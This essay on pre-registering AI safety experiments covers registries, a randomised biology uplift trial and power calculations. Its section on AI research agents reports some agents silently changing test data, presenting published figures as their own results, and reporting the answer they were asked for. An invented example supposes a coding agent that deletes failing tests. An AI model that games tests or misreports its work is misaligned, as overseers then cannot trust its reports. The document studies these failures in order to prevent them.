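Registered reports rely less on researchers' honesty, but someone has to review the plan first. In a column for *AI Magazine*, the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen checked the websites of the twenty top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. He also looked in *Royal Society Open Science*, which publishes them, and found none on AI.

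He considered several excuses for this and rejected them all. AI isn't mostly theory, since he and a colleague had found that 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental. He also argued that the field isn't already so rigorous that it has nothing to gain, citing researchers who couldn't reproduce many recent results on recommender systems and others who found that several supposed improvements to image-generating models weren't improvements.

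Of the objections to registered reports, Gundersen takes delay most seriously. Most AI conferences have one deadline and one round of reviews, whereas a registered report needs two rounds with an experiment in between. He thinks registered reports may not suit new ideas, because a rival could publish first, and that they belong in journals. Even so, he concludes that he can't build a case against registered reports.

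Delay also matters because developers release new AI models every few months. By the time a registered report on a particular model appears, people may have stopped using that model. At the 2021 workshop, the process took more than seven months. Authors submitted plans by 19 September, heard the decision on 22 October, and had until 7 May to hand in results.

Only about a month of that was spent judging the plans, and reviewers had just over a week to write their reviews. Most of the rest was set aside for running experiments, and many safety experiments don't need that long. A company could have a colleague read a two-page plan in an afternoon. Plain pre-registration is faster still because it needs only a timestamp, but evidence from psychology suggests that it achieves less. Conference review is too slow for urgent safety tests, but that is a poor reason to run them without a written plan.

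### Registries for safety experiments

People in and around AI safety have considered building their own registry. Giles, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, set up an early one called the *Anti Publication Bias Registry* for any experiment related to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Anyone could describe a planned experiment on a wiki and edit the description later, and the edit history would expose blatant cheating.

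Commenters liked the idea, though one doubted that it would get much use. Even this handful of enthusiasts produced one vague plan and one registration that came after the result. A second commenter couldn't tell what one of the first entries, a test of welcome messages on Facebook, was comparing. A third asked how to register a neural network for predicting earthquakes when the project's status was already "failed", and then added it.

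Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* later made a more ambitious proposal specifically for AI safety. It would combine a registry with a journal that accepted negative results and, ideally, guaranteed to publish registered studies. Researchers could see what others had already tried, and anyone forecasting how an AI system would behave could use failures as well as successes.

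Most of his post is about what could go wrong. Readers learn almost nothing from a failed experiment unless they trust that the researchers were competent, so someone would have to check the quality of submissions. The people best able to do that may have better uses for their time. Companies would keep some of their work private. Negative results take effort to write up, and there is little reward for publishing them in a journal that nobody respects. Researchers who could see each other's plans might all pursue the same few ideas, though this might also keep them from all making the same mistake.

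A problem more specific to the field is that some safety research is dangerous to publish, for example because it shows how to make a model do harm. Including such work in the registry would draw attention to it, but leaving it out could create gaps that show a novice where to look. Researchers who registered a study and then withheld the result would also reveal information. Scher isn't fully convinced by the point about gaps, since it would count against any clear overview of the field.

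He concluded that a registry "doesn't seem like a very good idea", given the cost and the low chance of success. He preferred cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results, or well-known researchers speaking in favor of publishing them.

He was probably right about the registry, but most of his objections are to making plans public and running a journal. They don't apply to a developer who files a dated plan internally, where the plan is easy to keep secret and nobody has to be persuaded to join. His point about competence still applies, which is a reason to include checks like the one on the judging model in the first section.

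### A safety trial with a named outcome

Some of the research that developers and governments rely on looks much more like medical research. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 biology novices to test whether a language model's help improved their laboratory work. Such trials matter because a model that turns novices into competent biologists might also help someone who wants to cause harm.

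On the primary outcome, 5.2% of the people with a language model succeeded (four people), compared with 6.6% of those without one (five people). The difference was not statistically significant and, if anything, favored the group without a language model. After seeing the results, the researchers also fitted a statistical model, which estimated that help from a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with wide uncertainty.

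Without a named primary outcome, someone worried about AI could have led with a 40% increase, and someone who wanted to reassure the public could have reported only the four successes against five. Because the trial had one, readers know which result was the test and can treat the 1.4 as a hypothesis for the next study. They should still compare the paper with its registered plan before relying on this, because Goldacre's team found that medical papers had often changed their outcomes without saying so.

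Naming an outcome in advance doesn't make a small trial informative, though. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with the language model to about 6 points better. At the top of that range, the model would have nearly doubled the success rate. A trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase in the primary outcome, from 6.6% to 9.2%. The result therefore rules out a very large effect on this outcome, but a trial of 153 people is too small to prove that language models don't help novices.

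The trial doesn't reveal how common pre-registration is in AI safety, and it differs from experiments on chatbots because its participants were people.

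## Do AI research agents run slanted or uninformative experiments?

Vaccaro's anchoring experiments showed that a person could pick almost any result from thousands of runs. They did not show whether an AI agent would do the same on its own. Several research teams have now recorded how agents behave when they run or analyse studies themselves. With neutral instructions, the agents rarely searched for a flattering result, but some changed their data without saying so, and others gave up on promising ideas after tests that were too small to be informative. When the instructions favoured one answer, some agents reported that answer.

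An agent can go wrong through lack of skill as well as bias. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's ability to find the truth from the integrity to report it. It notes that writing on the replication crisis usually assumes that leading researchers have the ability and that pressure leads them astray. We can't make the same assumption about agents.

### What agents do with neutral instructions

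Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a research task and produce a finished paper. The team invented a puzzle so that the answers couldn't have been in the systems' training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule (say, exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol) determines whether it is accepted or rejected. The systems had to develop a program that learned the rule from examples.

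To catch a system that trained on the test answers, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system trained on the test answers in any of its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above this expected maximum in five runs, including three scores of 100%. It had tested its program on part of the data or on new data it had generated, and it didn't always mention this in its papers. Agent Laboratory also switched test data in two runs and disclosed neither switch. In one, it logged faster training or prototyping as the reason.

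Both systems also chose data sets arbitrarily. Luo and colleagues gave them 20 data sets of varying difficulty, with random names and in random order, and asked them to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy data sets, but only when it could see the best previous score on each one. The easiest of the five difficulty levels then made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when the scores were hidden. This tilted the study towards easy tests, but it wasn't p-hacking, because the system chose the data sets before running anything.

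The systems chose measures just as haphazardly. Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid versions of accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one would look worse than the other. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it made the results look worse. When the instructions listed colour-weighted accuracy first, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and substituted others, such as the F1 score. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system picked measures to make its results look better.

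They did find a slant in how the systems chose which results to pursue. Each system produces several versions of a study, and an automatic scoring step picks one to develop further or report. The team took five versions from each of 20 projects, ranked so that the same version did best in training, validation and testing, and then reversed only the test scores. A scoring step that ignored the test set would have kept choosing the same version. Instead, Agent Laboratory's preference for that version fell from 78.5% of trials to 43.5%, and The AI Scientist v2's fell from 82% to 31.5%. In almost half of its trials, The AI Scientist v2 chose the version that had done worst in training and validation.

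This inflates results more when the test is small. If five versions are equally good, the best score among them will be too high by about 1.2 standard errors on average (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measurement). With the 10,000 test items that Luo and colleagues used, that is about half a percentage point. But suppose an agent tries five equally useless kinds of extra training on a chatbot that complies with 12% of harmful requests, and tests each kind on 200 conversations. On average, the best of the five will appear to cut compliance by about 2.7 percentage points, more than half of the five-point fall that the developer in the first section required.

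Both systems are old now. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. The selection fault came from software that showed test scores to the scoring step too early, which a developer can fix without a better model. The undisclosed changes to data are more worrying because they came from the system's own decisions about how to finish the job.

Readers of the finished papers had little chance of spotting any of this. Luo and colleagues asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for each of the four faults in 200 projects, half of which contained it. Given only the paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, but it also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only ten projects in a hundred had a fault, a model with the same accuracy would catch about eight of them and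 wrongly flag 27 of the 90 sound ones. The team had inserted some of the faults by hand, so the model might do better or worse on faults that arise naturally.

A complaint on the forum LessWrong offers some evidence that AI research agents mistake noise for real results. In the discussion *outrunning your headlights*, one user says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, often proposes writing a paper about a technique that improved training loss by 0.001, but usually notices the problem if it calculates a p-value. This is one person's impression, and researchers can ask for a p-value without pre-registering a study.

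### When someone asks for a particular answer

Newer agents have had a harder test in social science, where researchers can compare them with human teams who analysed the same data. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already tackled. The agents were Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each had to write a plan of up to 750 words before it ran any analysis, so every run included a rough form of pre-registration.

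The team ran each agent 20 times with each of three sets of instructions. One set was neutral. In another, the team told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. In the third, which the team called confirmatory, they told the agent to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

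| Agent | Neutral: runs reporting support | Told that it believes the hypothesis | Told to select matching results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

A stated belief made little difference to the agents' results. The small rises in the table could easily be due to chance, and neither agent's average estimate shifted noticeably. But human teams that opposed immigration produced somewhat more negative estimates than neutral teams.

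The confirmatory instruction changed Claude Code's conclusions much more than its estimates. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, a difference within the range of chance. But the share of runs in which Claude Code reported support for the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. The slant entered when Claude Code interpreted the statistics. In the chatbot case, the equivalent would be a report with an accurate table of compliance rates under a summary claiming that the extra training works, which someone who checked only the table would approve.

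Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. With neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as requiring at least four of six outcomes to be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory instruction, only eight did.

Judging by their figures, this seems to be only part of the explanation. In the neutral condition, none of the 11 runs with a rule reported support. In the confirmatory condition, 18 runs reported support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have reported support. Some of those rules were probably easier to satisfy, since only two plans had strict counting rules, compared with six in the neutral condition. Claude Code also seems to have applied its rules less often. Ten of the neutral conclusions quoted the rule in the plan, compared with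 two of the confirmatory ones. In one run, it acknowledged that the verdict depended on which summary it used, then chose a looser count over the test that its main analysis called for.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes a written plan will restrain an agent. Claude Code wrote these plans after reading an instruction to look for a particular answer, so the instruction could influence the rule as well as the conclusion. A rule would be harder to slant if someone else fixed it beforehand and a person or a short script applied it to the numbers.

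The experiment tells us more about Claude Code's obedience than about any bias of its own, because it was asked for matching results and produced them, as a junior researcher might have done. But a manager who reads the conclusion without seeing the instruction will still be misled. The result also rests on one question and one agent, since the instruction barely affected Codex.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a similar pattern across more models and questions, in 4,946 runs. They tested four older models, two from Anthropic and two from the Chinese Qwen family, on three data sets. The first covers whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The second comes from a randomised trial of AI coding assistance by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third is an American election survey with questions about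 television news. Each run specified the exact quantity to estimate, but the agent chose how to clean the data and which statistical model to use.

The instructions ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. Between these two extremes, the share of runs that reported support for the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 points on the METR trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference, as did the stated belief in the immigration study.

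Another model audited the full transcript of each run. It rejected about 22% of runs when the instructions didn't ask for support for the hypothesis, and more than half when they did. In pilot runs, some agents invented their results and others recited the published football finding instead of analysing the data. The audit narrowed the gap in results between instructions but didn't close it, because many of the slanted analyses were defensible.

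Even among the analyses that passed the audit, estimates from the election survey ranged from negative to positive. Someone can therefore p-hack without giving an agent slanted instructions, by running it repeatedly and keeping the result they like. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code, but readers can't tell from a prompt how many other runs its author discarded.

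They also gave agents the written method of one of the human teams that had studied referees, and the agents' estimates then clustered around that team's result. This is encouraging evidence for detailed plans, but it comes from a single method on a famous data set, and the agents may have seen the published answer in training.

### When the expected answer is in view

Merely seeing a result can also bias agents towards it. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex, running slightly older models than in the immigration study, to reproduce 221 results from 54 published papers. Ten were impossible to reproduce because data or code was missing, and the right response was to say so. The team repeated these ten tasks three times in each condition.

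| Agent | Impossible tasks correctly identified, with code and data only | With the published paper too | With the paper and an instruction to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents got these tasks wrong, they tended to present numbers from the paper as their own output. Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3% when it had the paper but no instruction to match it, and to 70% when it had both. The study attributes the fall to 70% to the instruction, but for Claude Code, seeing the answer seems to have been the cause. Codex got noticeably worse only when the instruction was added. These percentages are rough because there were only ten tasks.

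Both agents got slightly more of the full set of tasks right when they could see the paper. But the study also suggests a risk of pre-registration. If a task file includes a prediction that compliance will fall from 12% to 7%, an agent whose experiment crashes has a plausible number to fill in. This is a guess, since the study did not test registered predictions, but it is a reason to consider whether the agent running an experiment needs to read the forecast.

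### Experiments that settle nothing

The best evidence on uninformative work comes from agents that had to choose their own experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 six days to answer each of the questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agent had $3,000 to spend on AI models, plus computing time for experiments. The submissions' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

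One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. Both authors rejected the agent's work, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1.

Their complaints were mostly about what the experiments could establish. David Africa, of the UK AI Security Institute, called the choices in the persona paper "bizarre" and wrote that "the results seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". In the tables paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, of the University of Toronto, called this a "huge leap". Both also found the writing hard to follow.

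Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring faults:

- The agents misjudged what would count as an answer. They tested hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets, then presented weak negative results as substantive findings.
- They responded to criticism of a design by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, rather than by designing a better experiment.
- They didn't return to better ideas. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.
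- They used their resources badly. Both left more than half of the money for AI models unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions to use it.
- They drifted from their instructions, including rules on how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how many pages to write.

The agent on the persona project planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. After five hours it had some basic positive results from one method, and it never tried the others. More often, the agents abandoned ideas because a small test had failed. They tended to start with their most ambitious hypothesis, so hasty rejections left them with the weakest one.

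A small test can easily lead an agent to reject a good idea. Suppose extra training cuts a chatbot's compliance from 12% to 7%. If an agent holds 50 conversations with each version, it has about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference at p < 0.05. An agent that drops every idea after one failed test of this size would discard about six in seven equally good ideas. The log would contain nothing that looks like misconduct, because the agent ran a real experiment and reported it honestly.

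An experiment can also be uninformative because its result is nearly guaranteed. The persona agent had a second copy of the model review its paper, and the reviewer warned that training on a harmless tone and then finding no harmful actions was "close to definitional". Such reviews caught many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but they listed the serious problems alongside a lot of minor ones, and the agent gave both similar weight. The agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision.

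Kirgis and colleagues examined all the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to strengthen a claim. Instead, the agents mostly started with marketable claims and replaced them with negative results when the evidence didn't hold up. Some of the study's collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking (getting a high score by a route that defeats the purpose of the task). Both agents showed a milder slant when the outside AI reviewers disagreed, giving too much weight to the most lenient reviewer and citing its recommendation in their final reports.

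Another incident looks a little like confirmation bias. After the agent on the tables project had committed to a negative finding, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse it. The agent checked the statistics and found an error. The check was useful, but an agent that checks only unwelcome results will keep the errors that favour its conclusion. One case isn't enough to tell whether this agent would have checked a welcome result as carefully.

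The study is small, with two main runs, two pilots and one repeat with a different agent. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. Still, the repeat, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, produced nearly all the same faults. The graders also liked some things, including the literature reviews and a few minor findings, and the agents did all the engineering without help.

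### From survey data to safety experiments

The persona project is the closest of these studies to safety research, so its faults should carry over fairly directly to safety experiments. A researcher at a government safety institute set the question, and the agent trained language models and measured their behavior, as many safety experiments do. Undisclosed changes to data should carry over too, because any agent short of time can test a safeguard on 40 conversations instead of 400 without reporting the change.

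Agents in the social-science studies analysed existing data, whereas an agent that tests a chatbot also writes the requests, simulates the user and instructs the judge. This gives it more ways to influence the results, so the finding that Claude Code's estimates barely moved may not hold for chatbot tests. Comparing two compliance rates does take fewer statistical decisions than estimating the effect of immigration across many countries, but that may not do much to prevent slanted results. Instructions had their largest effect on the METR data, which came from a randomised trial and should also have been fairly simple to analyse.

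Pressure may also be more common in safety work than the neutral conditions suggest. A developer could easily ask an agent to "show that the new training reduces compliance" without meaning to request anything improper, and some agents work towards a score that rises when a safeguard appears to succeed. The studies tested explicit requests for favourable results and found that statements of belief alone had little effect. The developer's request falls somewhere between the two, and its effect is harder to predict.

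There is only weak evidence, then, that agents left to themselves only confirm what they expected. There is better evidence that they are careless, using small samples, making substitutions without recording them and committing too early to one idea. It is less clear whether they choose experiments that couldn't change anyone's decision, because none of these studies tied a decision to the result. In the persona and tables projects, agents ran experiments that couldn't settle a research question, which is a related but different failing.

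A pre-registered task could address much of the carelessness by fixing the data, the sample size and the main measure before the agent starts, but only if the agent followed the plan. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment were told to stay within nine pages, and both submitted papers that ran onto a tenth.

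## What does a safety experiment written as a pre-registered task contain?

An agent can follow a plan exactly and still choose freely wherever the plan leaves something open, so whoever writes the plan needs to know which choices can change the result. Vaccaro lists 31 such choices for experiments on AI agents. Some are familiar from psychology, such as which outliers to remove or which of several outcomes to report. Others arise because the subject is software. A researcher can switch to a newer version of the model after seeing early results, keep or wipe its memory between trials, or allow it more reasoning in one condition than in another. They can also resend a question the model refused to answer, change the rate at which they send requests, or move an instruction from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) into the user's message.

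A few choices with a few options each can produce thousands of configurations. Vaccaro's anchoring experiment had 2,430, formed by combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor sizes, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, some configurations scored below zero and others above 1. A plan that fixed everything except the model would still leave nine results to choose from.

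### Templates that already exist

Vaccaro's template covers most of her list. Researchers using it give the exact version of each model ("gpt-4-0125-preview", not "GPT-4"), the full text of every prompt, and limits on length, time and retries. If another model scores the answers, they fix its version and prompt too. They name the primary outcome and the statistical test, and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. To show that a finding holds across several models, they must list all the models beforehand and report on each one afterwards.

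The economist John Horton and his colleagues wrote that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of pre-registering experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that this same low cost makes an undisclosed search easy. Another objection is that any single registered configuration is arbitrary, so she proposes registering a grid of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining the results. A grid suits safety work well, because a safeguard that works with only one wording of a harmful request isn't much use.

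*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol for planning and reporting evaluations of AI systems, from setting goals to writing the final report. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase, before collecting data, and explain any departures from it at the end of the sixth. As part of the checklists, they describe the uncertainty they want to resolve and state how precise the result must be. In one worked example comparing two face-recognition systems, the evaluation succeeds if it can show that the new system is significantly better, significantly worse, or no different. Showing no difference takes much more data than people tend to expect.

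The protocol has two gaps if the evaluator is a research agent. Carro and colleagues let evaluators revise the analysis after a first look at the data if they document why. This is sensible for a team getting to know a new system, but an agent could use it to justify almost anything. They also don't cover in detail how results should determine deployment because, they say, it depends on the context. For example, a 1% error rate may be acceptable in an image classifier and catastrophic in a self-driving car. Evaluators decide on next steps in the sixth phase, when they already know the results.

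The closest thing to a plan written by an agent comes from brain imaging. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to fill in a machine-readable plan before it computes any results. Its example is a test of whether the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is smaller in people with dementia. The plan states the predicted direction, the variables to adjust for, the data set for the first test and another for the replication, the number of comparisons, and the conditions for reporting the finding as supported. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, then checks those conditions.

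Wei and colleagues tried this on 150 claims with deliberate flaws, such as comparing patients with healthy people who had mostly been scanned at other sites. Their system wrongly supported at most 3% of these claims, compared with 23% to 38% for the alternatives, which included letting a language model judge. But its strictness also meant that it accepted at most 61% of the claims that the scientific literature supports. The 3% figure somewhat overstates the system's reliability, because the team designed the flawed claims to violate the requirements that the system checks. The plans are for analysing existing scans, so they don't specify prompts or simulated users, and they end with a verdict on a claim rather than an action.

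Tasks for AI can serve some other purposes without containing a hypothesis. Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* offered $200 to $2,000 for each contribution to a data set meant to help determine whether AI can assist with alignment research. METR's *Desiderata* is a guide to writing tasks that measure agents' general ability.

Nobody seems to have published a template for safety experiments assigned to research agents. The thirteen fields below combine parts of these documents with a few additions, and nobody has tested the combination.

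### Turning a request into a claim

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer has a coding agent, and some of the agent's tasks are impossible because a test its code must pass contradicts the instructions. The agent should say so, but in 20% of impossible tasks it tampers with the tests instead, for example by deleting the one that fails. An engineer thinks that a change to the agent's training halves this rate, and sends a research agent a one-line request: "Check that the new training makes the agent more honest, and write up the results."

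*Claim and rival explanations.* *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes hypotheses that "read as scientific but encode no implicit experiment". "The new training makes the agent more honest" is an example. *OSF Pre-registration*, the Open Science Framework's online registry form, asks for specific, testable hypotheses and for the direction of any directional one. "The new training lowers the share of impossible tasks in which the coding agent tampers with the tests" would qualify.

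A rival explanation is another way to get the same result. Tampering might fall because the retrained agent has become worse at editing files, in which case it should also solve fewer ordinary tasks. Or the agent may have learned to tamper in ways that the detector misses. A person can check for this by reading some of the runs that the detector passed as clean. If 5% of them contain hidden tampering, reading 100 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one case. Writing down these rivals gives the research agent two more measurements that it might not have thought to take.

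*Baseline and its source.* The team should compare the retrained agent with the coding agent that customers use now, including any instruction it already has to leave the tests alone. The team should also explain in the plan where the 20% baseline came from. Suppose they tried five wordings of the task, with 20 runs each, and kept the one that produced the most tampering. Even if the true rate is 20% for all five, the wording they kept will show about 30% on average, by luck. If they then run only the retrained agent and find 20%, they will wrongly conclude that the training cut tampering by a third. Running the current agent again alongside the retrained one prevents this.

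### Fixing the measurement

*Primary outcome.* A measure can reach its target even when what it is meant to capture is absent. In one worked example, Carro and colleagues apply their protocol, after the fact, to a 2023 study that searched for prompts that made GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, write falsehoods. GPT-3 did this in response to about 30% of ordinary prompts, and the target was above 70%. The prompts found using a falsehood detector trained on human judgements reached 74%. Those found using a detector trained on ChatGPT's judgements reached 76%, but the resulting text showed no particular tendency to be false, and much of it was toxic or looked like scraps of code. Under a plan that named only the 70% target, both results would have counted as successes.

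In the coding example, the outcome could be the share of runs in which a script finds any change to the test files or to the settings that control them. This measure also counts harmless reformatting, but it leaves the research agent nothing to interpret.

The task specifies the exact models, prompts and settings, because an overlooked setting can produce a spurious effect. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, had one AI model write software tests and a second model, the critic, add tests for bugs the first had missed. The aim was to test whether a critic from a different company would catch more bugs. An early analysis found an enormous difference (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶), but almost all of it arose because a limit on output length had cut off the wordier model's replies. The corrected analysis found no clear difference.

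Otterson had fixed his hypotheses, the programs to be tested and the criteria for success before paying for any runs, but the error still went unnoticed until a review of the finished analysis. So the plan needs to specify the output limit and how the research agent will detect and count runs that reach it.

Evaluators often leave such settings out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Its reporting framework includes pre-registration but leaves commitments made before a run to separate systems. Few people seem to use those systems. Someone who is building a tool for such commitments, and so has an interest in the gap, reports on a Manifund funding page that Reuel's team found the pre-registration field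 filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks.

*Exclusions.* Suppose the retrained agent tampers in 34 of 200 runs, and another 30 runs time out without any tampering. Its tampering rate is 17% if the time-outs count and 20% if the research agent drops them as failed runs, which is enough to turn a modest improvement into none. Either rule is defensible, but keeping the time-outs is safer because the training may have caused them. If a run crashes before the coding agent does anything, the research agent can repeat it instead.

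*Stopping rule.* The plan needs one rule for ending a run and another for ending the study. Otterson's critic stopped after two rounds in a row without catching a new bug, or after four rounds in total. Without a limit like this, the research agent could give one version more time than the other. The study should end after a fixed number of runs, so that nobody can check the results partway through and stop when they look favorable.

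The research agent can write the analysis script before it has any data and test it on made-up results. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of AI systems that act in a computer game and a simulated factory, ran every analysis script on positive and negative controls first. In the tampering experiment, the script should find an effect in made-up data where tampering halves, and none in data where it stays the same.

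The plan should also specify how many comparisons the research agent may make. Wei and colleagues correct for the largest of three counts: the tests listed in the plan, the tests in the agent's logs, and the tests it actually fitted. If the plan lists one test but the agent logged twelve, the significance threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.004.

### How many runs?

The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of runs needed for each version:

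n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power. For a fall from 20% to 10%,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.10² ≈ 196.

The engineer plans 200 runs of each version and writes in the draft plan, "If tampering falls significantly, we will adopt the training."

This covers only one possible result. A colleague asks what result would make the team abandon the training, and the engineer writes "no significant difference". Suppose, then, that the training does nothing and both versions tamper in 20% of runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

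± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ ± 0.078,

or about 8 percentage points either way. The team would happily adopt a change that cut tampering by 5 points, and this result is compatible with a fall of 5 points, or even 7. It gives no grounds for abandoning anything.

To abandon the training on good evidence, the team needs the whole interval to lie below a 5-point fall. If the training does nothing, a study with 200 runs per version has only a 24% chance of achieving that, and only if the new version happens to look about 3 points *worse* than the old one. For an 80% chance, the team needs

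n = 7.84 × (2 × 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.05² ≈ 1,000

runs per version, five times as many. Halving the difference that matters multiplies the number by four. The rest of the increase comes from the greater variability of two rates of 20%, compared with one of 20% and one of 10%.

To answer the colleague's question, the engineer had to put a number on "doesn't work", which exposed the flaw in the draft. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a change that worked, but it couldn't reliably identify one that didn't. A worthless change would usually have produced an ambiguous result, and the engineer could have called it "promising, but underpowered" and asked for another study.

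If the training does nothing, the smaller study still has about a 70% chance of ruling out the 10-point fall the engineer claimed, and 250 runs per version would raise that to 80%. If the training were so expensive that only a halving would justify it, 250 would be enough. The right number therefore depends on the smallest improvement that would change the decision, which statistics alone can't determine. Whether the extra 1,600 runs are worth paying for depends on the value of information, meaning the expected gain from deciding after seeing the result rather than before.

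The calculation depends on accurate inputs. If the old version's true rate were 10% rather than 20%, detecting a halving would take about 430 runs per version instead of 200.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent. A research agent that is short of impossible tasks might run 100 of them ten times each, but attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. If the correlation between them is 0.2, 1,000 runs give about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 357 independent ones. Giving both versions the same tasks recovers some of the lost precision, because an unusually tempting task then counts against both.

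Otterson's first experiment showed how much a shared starting point matters. The model wrote new initial tests for each condition, and in five attempts on one program, these tests caught 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 bugs before the critic did anything. His second experiment gave every condition the same initial tests. This time the critic from the other company did better, but much of the difference came from a single repetition, and some came from technical failures in the comparison condition.

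### Saying what each result will lead to

*Decision rule.* In Vaccaro's template, the decision rule is for interpreting the result. A researcher gives a significance threshold, for example, or the smallest effect that will count. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* has a fuller version. Before testing a new decision-making system, the team defined three verdicts:

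- It would count as a failure if the lower end of the interval for its advantage over the old system was zero or less.
- Strong success required a clear advantage, a remaining shortfall in decision quality of at most 2 percentage points, and good evidence that this shortfall was smaller than the loss caused by slow decisions.
- Anything else would be a partial success.

Every possible result gets exactly one verdict, so nobody can add a category after seeing the results. But "failure" covers both a system that clearly doesn't help and a study too small to tell whether it helps, which repeats the engineer's mistake. The verdicts also don't commit anyone to an action.

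*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities, treats the way results inform decisions as something the public should be able to see. It applies to reports that developers write after testing. For an experiment that an agent will run, the developer can write that part first:

- **Adopt** the training if the estimated fall is at least 5 points and the interval excludes zero.
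- **Abandon** it, and move the engineers to other work, if the whole interval lies below a 5-point fall.
- Otherwise, leave it out of this release and record the result as **inconclusive**. The team may register a larger test.

Anyone can then work out how often each verdict would come up, before paying for a single run.

| True rate of tampering after the training | Runs per version | Adopt | Abandon | Inconclusive |
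|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no effect) | 200 | under 3% | 24% | 74% |
| 20% (no effect) | 1,000 | under 1% | 80% | 20% |
| 15% | 200 | 26% | under 3% | 71% |
| 15% | 1,000 | 50% | under 3% | 48% |
| 10% (the engineer's claim) | 200 | 81% | under 1% | 19% |
| 10% (the engineer's claim) | 1,000 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

Even with the larger study, if the training really does cut tampering by 5 points, the team will adopt it only half the time, because half of all estimates will fall below the 5-point threshold. A team that would strongly regret missing such an improvement should lower the threshold or add more runs. This is much easier to settle before the experiment than after an estimate of 4.6 points, when the engineer wants to round up.

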